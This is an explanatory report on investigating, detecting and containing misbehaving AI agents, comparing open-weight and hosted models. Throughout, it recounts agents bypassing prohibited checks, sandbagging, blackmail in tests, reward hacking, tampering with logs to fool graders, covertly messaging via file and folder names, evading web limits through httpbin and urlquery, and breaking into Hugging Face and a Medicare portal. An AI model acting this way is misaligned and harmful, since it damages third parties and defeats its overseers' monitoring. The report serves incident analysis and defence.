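*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that aviation investigators use to study human error. It sorts the causes of incidents into three kinds. System factors are choices that developers made when they built the agent, such as its training data, standing instructions and harness. Contextual factors are specific to the job, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent comes across. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. The term doesn't assume that agents think as people do.

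A single incident can involve all three. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The email was a contextual factor, and the harness's failure to filter it was a system factor. The model may have mistaken the hidden instructions for its user's, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information which had happened. To find out, they would have needed the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning and a record of changes to Copilot's defences.

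| Evidence | What it can show | Does it come with open weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | What the agent read and did, and what came back | No |
| Prompts | What the developer and the user asked for | No |
| Harness | Whether the surrounding software lost, altered or failed to block something | Not usually |
| Tool permissions | What the agent could reach, and with whose credentials | No |
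| Written reasoning | Which plans and assumptions the agent stated | Not for the original episode |
| Training history | Which behaviour the developer rewarded | Rarely |
| The model | How it behaves when conditions change | Yes |

Downloading an open-weight model reliably gives investigators only the model itself. Whoever ran the agent holds most of the other evidence, and for an open-weight model that may be a small company that kept no logs. The model's developer never saw the session. A hosted model's provider often did, so investigators can have a better record of an incident when the model is closed than when it is open.

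Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and keep them longer if an investigation begins. At the time, Anthropic kept requests and answers for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. Under zero data retention, the provider has little to give an investigator.

### Rerunning the episode

An investigator who has the weights can load the same version of the model, restore the files and messages as they were just before the harmful act, and let the agent continue. Model outputs are usually partly random, so a single rerun is weak evidence. The investigator has to run the episode many times, count how often the behaviour recurs, then change one factor and count again.

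Suppose, in an invented case, that a company asks an agent to free some disk space and the agent deletes the backups. Its written reasoning mentions a deadline. The logs show that it had also read a note saying "old copies can go". The investigator reruns the last step 200 times under each of four conditions:

| Condition | Runs that delete the backups | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 30% |
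| Deadline removed | 58 | 29% |
| Note removed | 8 | 4% |
| Request adds "keep all backups" | 2 | 1% |

If the true rate is 30%, 200 runs will usually give a rate between 24% and 36%, so removing the deadline made no detectable difference. The note accounts for most of the deletions, even though the agent's reasoning mentioned only the deadline. The agent also nearly always obeys a clear rule, which suggests the company should change its instructions or permissions before anyone retrains the model.

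Real episodes are harder to restore. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says investigators need at least the full transcript and snapshots of the file system. Even these may not be enough if the agent used live websites, which will have changed since. Another language model can imitate the websites' replies, but this makes the restored episode somewhat less realistic.

Investigators can also study several factors together. AISI builds test environments in which it can vary 12 factors independently, runs many combinations on different models, and estimates statistically how much each factor contributes to misbehaviour. This takes a lot of computing, because even two settings per factor would give 4,096 combinations. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) showed that experiments which change one part of a situation can produce large amounts of data on the causes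 of model behaviour.

A hosted model is enough for many of these experiments. In a study by Hopman and colleagues, cited in the article on warning shots, removing one instruction from the prompt cut blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1, a closed model, from 86% of runs to 18%. Access to the weights gives investigators more control over the conditions, because the copy under study stays the same. It also lets them see all of the model's written reasoning, which hosted services often hide or summarise.

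### Examining internal activity

Some experiments require access to the model's internals. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can record if they have the weights. To study why training a model on bad examples in one narrow area can make it misbehave more widely, OpenAI used a tool that separates activations into more interpretable features. OpenAI found a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o, a closed model whose internals outsiders could not examine this way.

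When a company fine-tunes a public model and the result misbehaves, comparing the company's version with the original could help investigators. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The differences in activations over the first few words of random text were enough to reveal the subject.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, exaggerates the difference between two versions to bring out rare behaviour. At each step a model gives every possible next word a score. The method combines the scores from before and after an update:

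amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

Here α is a positive number that sets how much to exaggerate the change. If the update made a harmful answer slightly more likely, the amplified scores make it much more likely, so behaviour that normally appears once in a million samples can be found with far fewer. The investigator then knows what to look for in the ordinary model, but still has to measure how often the ordinary model does it.

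Weights may be of little use to investigators who don't know what to look for. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) tested methods for finding hidden bad behaviour and concluded that, for language models, the effective ones needed hints about what that behaviour was. With a hint, standard methods could expose it, including some that used only the model's answers. In an incident, the hint comes from the logs, which is one reason investigators may learn little from weights without logs.

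### What tests on open models found

The most detailed example in *If we had a misalignment warning shot* concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Researchers asked it to add an automatic check to a software library and then commit a small file. The library already contained many errors that the check would catch, so the commit failed. Kimi could either fix all the errors or bypass the check, which its instructions prohibited. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, often after writing that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

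The researchers first tested whether Kimi cheated to avoid work. If so, it should cheat less when there were fewer errors to fix, and its cheating rate did fall steadily as they removed errors. They also considered whether it had misunderstood the task. If it had, it should sometimes have advised someone else in the same position to leave the errors alone, but it never did.

The investigators then let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, to check whether it was hiding what it had done. Kimi was no more likely to choose a narrow review after cheating than after honest work. The article concludes that the laziness was real but that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, meaning knowingly acting against the user's intent. It adds that the model might have recognised the test or failed to understand it.

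Researchers have also used open models to study problems found in earlier tests. In a variant of a METR programming test, Kimi often copied test answers into its solution. It stopped when the harness made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of copying answers, which suggested that poor judgement had caused the copying. DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model, did badly on purpose in a variant of a maths test whose documents said that a high score would affect its deployment. It often interpreted the documents as an instruction to underperform.

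A model's stated motives can mislead too. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used scenarios like those in which Anthropic had found models resorting to blackmail. They repeatedly regenerated the text that followed a chosen part of a model's reasoning and compared the outcomes. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model blackmailed anyone. Someone with only the original transcript could easily have mistaken those sentences for the cause of the blackmail.

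A misbehaviour seen in one model may not appear in another. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated Anthropic's blackmail and espionage scenarios on four models, using two prompting methods and running each combination three times, for a total of 48 runs. The models mostly refused, or ran out of space partway through what read like a refusal. Three runs could also easily miss a behaviour, since one as common as Kimi's workaround would fail to appear in three runs about two thirds of the time.

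These studies show that outsiders can explain some behaviour of open models without the developer's help. But the researchers built the situations themselves, so they had the prompts, harness and logs. Investigators of a real incident may have none of these. If the model that misbehaved is closed, testing an open model in its place gives only indirect evidence about what caused the incident.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI found with full access

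In September 2026, Anthropic published an investigation of cases in which its own models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic had largely accepted that explanation in July, but changed its view after further analysis, including reruns.

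At one point in the transcript, adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that it was or might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which the model acted outside the test stayed at about 45%. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly written this after only 1% of its actions. An explicit statement that the target was on the public internet did stop the model from uploading the package by its original route.

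Anthropic also examined the model's activations, but found only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. One of its tools can produce made-up explanations. Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. In this case, the evidence that required access to the model's internals was among the least certain.

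Even with full access, Anthropic found no definitive root cause for the biased reasoning when it searched models and training data going back to the Claude 4 series.

After the July intrusion, OpenAI learned more from training records. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the models in the incident. Someone with only the finished weights could have measured the tendency to cheat, but could not have looked up which tasks had rewarded it.

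OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions it uses in ChatGPT. An investigator who reruns a model in a different harness could therefore miss the behavior. For example, if an agent attacks infrastructure in 20% of runs under the original conditions and 0.2% under the new ones, an investigator who runs it 100 times in the new harness has about an 82% chance of seeing no attack.

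### The METR and Redwood inquiry

The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research is a good test of what outsiders can learn about a closed model when its developer invites them in. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material they saw dated from 7 July or later. The terms excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

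For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, bringing the total to about 1,300 after overlaps. METR says both return visits substantially deepened its understanding. If the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned, the investigators would have seen less than a quarter of these transcripts.

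OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It allowed the published report to quote 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

The most serious gap was that the investigators could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

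The inquiry still found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Early accounts had assumed they were trying to steal answers. Hugging Face could not have established this through its own forensic work, because it lacked most of the agents' messages and reasoning.

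Public weights would not have established these findings either, since they came from logs. But the finding about motive rests largely on reasons the agents gave in writing, and *Thought Branches* shows why such reasons need testing. One test would have been to change the scorer's rules, rerun the agents and see whether they still attacked. Releasing the research model would have allowed this, but it would also have given everyone a model that had just broken into another company.

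### Where the comparison with source code fails

Programmers write source code for people to read, so when Andres Freund investigated slow logins in 2024, he could trace the delay to a particular component and examine what it did. A model's weights usually contain no line such as "bypass the check if fixing the errors takes too long", so researchers have to infer such a rule from many runs, as they did with Kimi, or look for traces of it in activations.

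A model's weights are closer to a compiled program than to source code. The nearest equivalents of source code are the training data and training code, which developers usually keep private. Weights are in one way harder to understand than a compiled program, because a specialist can't translate them back into instructions. To inspect weights, outsiders also need hardware and enough of the original logs to set up repeated experiments.

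The comparison works better for the harness, which is ordinary software. Someone reading its code may be able to see that it gave an agent too many permissions or failed to pass on an error message. A developer can publish the harness without the weights, and for some incidents the harness would help outside investigators more.

### Inspection without public release

Ezell and colleagues propose secure access programmes, in which investigators would work on the developer's premises or use a special interface that exposes the model's internals. They would use the same model version and software as in the incident. Their report could then draw on both the logs and the weights without making either public.

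METR wants broader access than it had at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it asks that investigators be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data. In the most thorough investigations, they would also retrain the model without parts of its training data and measure how its behaviour changed. An open-weight release lets investigators run the released model, but usually doesn't give them access to the complete transcripts, staff or training data.

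Some of this access now exists. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to staff who may share confidential information. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check its account of what the model wrote. Governments can also get access before a release. For example, UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests of an early version of Claude Opus 4.5.

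However, the public may not be able to check the result. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though METR could disclose this. Anthropic could also have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it approved publication without redactions. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

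With open weights, a researcher the developer would never invite can repeat an experiment and publish a different conclusion. This is an advantage over private inspection, but only if someone has kept the evidence. A company that runs an open-weight agent should therefore save its own logs, file snapshots and harness versions, because the model's developer won't have them.

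## Detecting misbehaving agents

Whoever ran the agent usually has the best evidence, but someone must first notice that it misbehaved. Studies of software provided little evidence that openness speeds up detection. For AI agents, whether openness helps depends on what each party can already see and whether open weights let it see more.

### What providers, operators and victims can see

The provider of a hosted model can see its customers' prompts, the model's reasoning and the accounts involved, unless a data retention agreement limits this, so it can recognise the same pattern across many sessions. The operator, who runs the agent, sees the harness, including which tools the agent called and what those tools returned. The victim sees only effects, such as a strange request in a server log.

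| | Advantage | Blind spot | What open weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Can compare many customers' agents | Damage on other people's systems | Cannot see privately run copies |
| Operator | Knows the task, tools and permissions | Agents that other people run | Can monitor the model's full reasoning |
| Victim | Knows what normal activity looks like on its own systems | Who sent the agent, and why | Can test a suspected model, if it is public |

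OpenAI was both provider and operator in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but different companies often fill these roles. OpenAI describes another case in which the security company Irregular was testing OpenAI's models in an environment mistakenly connected to the internet. The test's fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one. Irregular investigated, found that the model had also used credentials to operate the site, and paused its tests.

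When someone runs an open-weight model privately, no provider monitors it. If the operator is careless or malicious, the victim may be the only one able to notice the agent misbehaving. But a careful operator can monitor the agent more closely than is possible with many hosted models, by having a second model read all of the agent's written reasoning and by recording its activations.

Operators also need to keep their logs where the agent can't alter them. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to fool automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the records its monitors read.

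A victim who suspects a particular open-weight model can run it against a copy of the affected system and see what traces it leaves. Hugging Face could not have done this in July, because it didn't know which model had attacked it and OpenAI had never released the main one.

### OpenAI's alerts before and after the attack

OpenAI was best placed to observe the agents, but it did not connect them with the attack until a week after the attack ended. Its technical report describes signs of trouble from late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed some unauthorised internet access. The agents had built the message board in Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages to OpenAI's test environment.

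On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones respond. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

The agents' activity overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July, and another alert followed on 5 July. This time, responders found an unauthorised user account and add-ons that let the agents run commands on the server. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer, JFrog. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response still did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Cybersecurity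 tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

The 19 July alert concerned unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack three days earlier, and OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's own data was affected. While investigating the alert, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1.

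On 20 July, OpenAI told Hugging Face about the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server. From these three matches, the companies could conclude that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI began containing it that day.

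Neither company had enough evidence to make this connection alone. OpenAI had the agents' messages and commands, while Hugging Face knew which of its systems the agents had reached. Access to the models' weights would not have helped either company match a hostname or an account.

The 27 June alert came two weeks before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Stopping that test might not have prevented the attack, since other agents could have found the same route later. But a provider's central view helps only if someone acts on what it shows, and OpenAI's staff let the test continue even after finding the message board.

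OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the models wrote openly about trying to deceive the graders. But OpenAI made the estimate with hindsight, and its older tools gave a much earlier warning. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and this rule may matter more than the monitoring system.

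Even with a provider's records, investigators can find it hard to see everything. METR (2026) says the transcripts it received were so long that it had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents", and that its data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI gave the investigators unusually high usage limits so they could process the material quickly.

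### How Hugging Face noticed the intrusion

Hugging Face uses a language model to pick out real threats from its security telemetry, the continuous records of activity on its machines. SANS reports that the agents' early probes were each too weak to trigger an escalation. The system identified the intrusion by connecting several signals.

A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is an intrusion, and that each of four warning signs is ten times as common in intrusions as in normal sessions. A session with one sign has about a 0.1% chance of being an intrusion, which is too low to justify waking anyone. If the signs are independent, a session with all four has about a 50% chance. Real warning signs often occur together for harmless reasons, so the actual chance would be lower.

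As at OpenAI, Hugging Face's technology had detected the activity, but the response was too slow. Its alerts had failed to reach the on-call team, and it has since changed them so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't name the model that sorts its telemetry, so the case is not evidence that open weights improved detection. An open-weight model would have a privacy advantage in this role, because a detection system reads records from the whole company every day, including many unrelated to an attack.

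When Anthropic checked its own tests after the July attack, it found that its models had accessed three companies' systems. Two of the companies didn't know until Anthropic told them, according to the technology site Techlore.

### The Australian Medicare breach

The Australian government also learned from the provider that an agent had broken into one of its systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises documents released in parliament that show how long it took the government to find out.

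Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW). It then broke into a statistics portal that Services Australia, a government agency, runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

The agent had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

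| Step | Date completed | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI records the incident internally | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Services Australia's security team sees the email | 11 September | About 36 hours |
| The team confirms the flaw | 15 September | Four days |

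OpenAI contacted the agency 83 days after the breach, and the confirmation came five days later. It emailed an address for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response. Three other government systems were potentially compromised, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

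The case partly supports central monitoring. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and Services Australia might never have learned of it otherwise. If a private operator had used an open-weight model, no provider would have had records to search. But OpenAI waited at least four weeks to tell the agency, and during that time anyone else who found the flaw its agent had discovered could have exploited it.

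### What outsiders found in public records

Outsiders can sometimes detect agents without access to the provider's records or the model's weights. In early September, researchers reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to exchange answers to a timed test. The researchers published their data, and Willison turned it into a database that anyone could search.

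Within hours of the report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, was sharing more sites that the agents had used. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for similar traces. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reports that by 10 September, six independent investigations had together found more than 10 previously undisclosed sites. Reuters adds that this activity did not amount to hacking.

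Some of the evidence had been public for months. Fortune (2026) reported that agents made almost 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. They also requested one news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. Those requests left the agents' queries about FBI crime data and one user's access key in a public log. As with flaws in open source code, public access did not guarantee that anyone would look. Once the first report showed what to look for, volunteers found more evidence within hours.

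In late September, a few days after the Medicare breach became public, the security company Asymmetric Security spent a weekend looking for related activity. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) uses only public data to reconstruct a method that agents had used to get around limits on their web access. The method combined two free services: httpbin, which can turn code in a link into a web page, and urlquery, which opens links in a browser and publishes a report on what happens.

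An agent put a small program into an httpbin link and asked urlquery to open it. The program fetched data from another website and copied it somewhere that urlquery would record, such as the page's title. The agent then read the data in urlquery's public report. The other website's logs would presumably show a visit from urlquery's browser, but not who had requested it. The report, however, could contain both the data and a link to the agent's code.

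Majid and colleagues found that agents had accessed test versions of several organisations' websites, including the AIHW's. As far as they know, all the data the agents retrieved there was public. They also found requests for configuration files on a climate research site and an attempt to trick a US Department of Education database into returning extra records, but no evidence that either had succeeded.

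The team couldn't rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data, because some of their methods had left records erased or inaccessible. Checking for such access would require OpenAI's transcripts or the targets' logs. Outsiders without access to the agents' models could use public records to discover the activity and explain how some of it worked, but those records did not show its full extent.

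### Open detection tools and shared indicators

Security teams have long shared malware signatures, which describe features of a malicious file, such as a particular sequence of bytes. Many write them in YARA, an open format, so that others can search their own files for the same features. Signatures work well when attackers reuse code. But an agent can write new code for each target, so a signature for one of its scripts may never match another file.

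Accounts, server names and habits may last longer. One such habit is using httpbin together with urlquery, which a website owner could search for. OpenAI and Hugging Face made their connection through a shared account, a hostname and credentials. Hugging Face removed or generalised credentials, hostnames and other indicators in its public replay of the attack. This avoids exposing sensitive details, but other victims cannot use the replay to search their logs for the same server.

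Companies can also share indicators privately. If Hugging Face already had the Artifactory hostname when it disclosed the attack on 16 July, sending it to the main AI developers might have let OpenAI recognise its own server up to four days sooner. This would have required trusted contacts at each developer, but not open weights.

Detection rules can also describe what an attacker does. The software company Elastic matched stages of the July attack to rules in its security products. It recommends looking for outcomes, such as a program reading stored credentials or contacting an unusual destination, even when a trusted AI tool started the program. Such a rule can still work after an agent rewrites its code. But Elastic made these matches after the attack, so they don't show how many alerts the rules would have raised at the time or how many would have been false.

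Openly released detection models can classify text that doesn't match a fixed rule. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Detecting a misbehaving agent also requires evaluating a sequence of actions against what the operator authorised. Reading a password file may be normal for an agent repairing a login system but alarming for one researching medical spending.

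Accuracy figures are available for narrower tasks. In Splunk's test, Mistral 7B caught nearly all the malicious PowerShell commands, but the test used individual commands, so it doesn't show how well the model would recognise an agent exceeding its authority over several hours. OpenAI says its own automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July runs it tested. OpenAI does not give a false alarm rate, and outsiders cannot run the same test.

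Tracing tools record what an agent does, so that a person or another model can check it. NVIDIA has released NOOA, an open source research framework for building harnesses, through a new industry alliance for open security tools. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says NOOA makes agents' behaviour easier to test, trace and audit, but gives no measurements. Such tools can work without open weights, because a harness can record the messages that pass between a model and its tools. Publishing a harness's code lets outsiders check whether it records every action.

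The alliance's members also contribute to SPIFFE/SPIRE, a system that lets software prove its identity cryptographically. A company could use it to admit only agents it recognises. This would help less against an agent that steals a recognised agent's credentials, as the July agents stole those of Hugging Face users.

### When attackers can study the detector

Attackers can download an open detector and test scripts against it without alerting anyone. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malicious scripts, and an attacker writes 100 versions of a script, each with an independent 5% chance of passing. The attacker has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that passes. Against a private detector on the victim's systems, the first attempt would have a 95% chance of raising an alarm.

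An agent might do this without human help. During the activity that triggered the 19 July alert, OpenAI's agents downloaded a published exploit for a Linux flaw and adapted it to the machine they were on. An agent with those skills could probably also test its code against a published detector. Swire's distinction between a hidden pit and a hidden camera also applies here, because secrecy protects a detector for longer if attackers cannot tell when it has detected them.

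Supporters of open detectors can reply that outsiders also find blind spots, which defenders can fix. Defenders can also follow Kerckhoffs's principle by publishing the detector's design and keeping its settings secret. Each organisation can retrain the detector on its own data, choose its own alert thresholds and add private rules. An attacker who has practised on the public version can't be sure of evading the customised one.

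A security team can plant decoy credentials that no legitimate user has reason to use, so any attempt to use one is strong evidence of an intrusion. SANS recommends using many decoys because agents cannot easily distinguish them from real credentials. The software that creates the decoys can be public as long as their locations stay secret.

The objection also applies less to agents that misbehave without trying to hide it. OpenAI found little evidence that its models had tried to deceive human reviewers, although they did try to fool automated graders. An agent that learns to treat a detector as another grader may try to fool it too, so operators should not rely on a public detector alone.

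## Stopping a misbehaving agent and repairing the model

Responders can isolate a misbehaving agent by revoking its credentials, closing its accounts and blocking its network access. They can also stop the model from running or correct its behavior. Each response requires control over something different, and open weights change who has that control.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
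| Cut the agent off | The victim, the operator, the provider and any service the agent uses | The victim, the operator and any service the agent uses |
| Stop the model running | The operator for its own agent, or the provider for everyone | Whoever controls the machine it runs on |
| Correct the model | The provider, for all users at once | Each owner, for its own copy |

### Cutting the agent off

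Hugging Face had cut off OpenAI's agents by 13 July 2026, a week before OpenAI began to contain them. It did not need to know which model was attacking, because it controlled the machines under attack. The model was running on OpenAI's computers. According to OpenAI, a script on Hugging Face's servers checked a public dataset every five seconds for new commands and uploaded the results there. Breaking that link would have stopped the commands from reaching those servers, even if the model had kept writing them. A victim can cut off an attacking agent in much the same way whether or not the model's weights are public.

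Revoking an agent's credentials can be difficult. Guidance on AI agents from ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, and five partner agencies warns against giving several agents the same key. OpenAI had given several agents the same key to its package server, Artifactory, so it could not revoke one agent's key without affecting the others. The guidance also describes systems that check an agent's permissions only when it starts, so a running agent may keep access that an administrator has revoked.

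In its first attempt at containment, on 5 and 6 July, OpenAI took the compromised server offline, removed the shared credential from new research jobs, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and limited the requests that agents could make. Tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents that could no longer leave messages in files began writing them in folder names. They had been trained while the earlier message board was in use, so closing particular routes did not remove their tendency to leave messages.

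Agents can also use material that earlier agents left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used them to make themselves administrators again. Stopping the earlier model would not have prevented this, because both were already on the server.

### How OpenAI shut its models down

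OpenAI's second response went much further. It began within hours of the 19 July alert and continued for ten days.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19–20 July | Stopped the ExploitGym hacking tests, then blocked them from running at all. Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories they had used for messages |
| By 23 July | Reported that it had shut down all jobs using the research model's family and locked down the weights |
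| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the research model, and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, usually from one point in its training. Developers keep many of them. The one that OpenAI found on 29 July had seen little use, and the shutdown reported six days earlier had missed it.

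This recall should have been easy, because only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model and the company had never released it. If OpenAI needed ten days to find every running version, a company with a less complete list of its models would probably need longer. Derived models add to the work, because a model trained from a misbehaving one may have inherited the behaviour.

OpenAI also reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised, started rebuilding the affected cluster and its storage, and removed Artifactory from the research environment. It then moved the model's checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. It withdrew the research model instead of repairing it.

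A provider that can recall a model still has to decide that the recall is worth the cost. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the attack, was still on sale when OpenAI published its report. OpenAI's reason for not withdrawing it is that the public version runs with safeguards that the tests had switched off. That may well be right, but withdrawing a product would also have cost OpenAI far more than withdrawing a research prototype.

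Providers sometimes reverse a public release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that is downloaded more than three million times a month.

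### The same attack by a publicly released model

If the July agents had instead been running on an open-weight model and nobody had known who was operating them, Hugging Face could still have detected them and cut them off as it did. It didn't know whose agents they were in the real case either. The differences would have appeared afterwards.

Finding the operator would have been the first difficulty. In July, OpenAI recognised the attack as its own because it had matching credentials and logs. An unknown operator might have the same evidence but never look at it, or might prefer to keep quiet. Investigators would then have to work back from the traces left at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had relayed some traffic through another company's application at Modal, a cloud provider, and used short-lived connections and public text-sharing sites. Those services might have had useful records,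 but some would have released them only under a court order, and others might already have deleted them.

Identifying the model would not have helped much. Even if a file left on a server had shown that the model was gpt-oss-120b, anyone who had ever obtained a copy would still have been a suspect, and the developer would have had no record of the session.

| | Identify the operator | Stop the agent | Recall the model |
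|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Only from traces on its systems | Only on its own systems | No |
| Cloud and web services | Possibly, from account records | If the agent depends on them | Only copies they run themselves |
| Model's developer | Unlikely | No | No, but it can publish a replacement |
| Site that offers the weights | Unlikely | No | It can only stop new downloads |
| Police | With enough records and foreign help | By seizing the machine | No |
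| Operator | Already known to itself | Yes | Only its own copies |

Whether anyone could have stopped the agents depends on where they were running. A cloud company can switch off a rented machine once it knows which one the agents are using. If the operator owned the hardware, the police would have had to find and seize it, possibly in another country. A careless operator might have stopped the agents once warned, while a malicious one could have moved them to new accounts.

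In the week before OpenAI began to contain its agents, some were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems. If the agents' operator had been unknown, they would have stayed uncontained with no obvious end, and could have moved on to another company. Hugging Face would have been safe from them only as long as its defences held.

Once the provider of a hosted model recognises that an agent is misbehaving, it can close the account or block the model without knowing who is behind the activity. It can't do this if the operator runs its own copy. Hosting still doesn't guarantee a better outcome, because someone can open an account under a false name or steal one, and a provider may not act promptly. OpenAI left its tests running in June after its own staff had seen warning signs.

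The thought experiment is more useful for planning than for estimating what an open-weight model could have done in July, because such models were several months behind the best closed ones in UK government tests.

### Why a model is harder to repair than a program

The July attack led to both kinds of repair. OpenAI told JFrog, the developer of Artifactory, about the flaws its agents had exploited, and the two companies reproduced the problems and checked the patches. Such a patch changes a limited amount of code. JFrog could test it by rerunning the original attack, and the same patch would work for other customers using that version of Artifactory. OpenAI had no comparable patch for the research model's tendency to attack infrastructure.

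Retraining adjusts a very large number of weights, and nobody can read them to check that the unwanted behaviour has gone. Testers have to run the model repeatedly, and even if it never misbehaves, they can only put an upper limit on how often it might. To be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 independent runs without misbehaviour (3 divided by the rate), each of which might take hours. Even that rate could be too high. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged messages in July. If each had an independent one in 10,000 chance of breaking out, there would be an 11% chance that at least one did, and it could then tell the others how.

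The tests also have to resemble the situations in which the model will work, because a retrained model may behave well in the tests and badly in a slightly different task. Software patches can also fail in unexpected conditions, and some of the patches discussed earlier were incomplete or introduced new errors, but a reviewer can usually see which inputs a patch handles.

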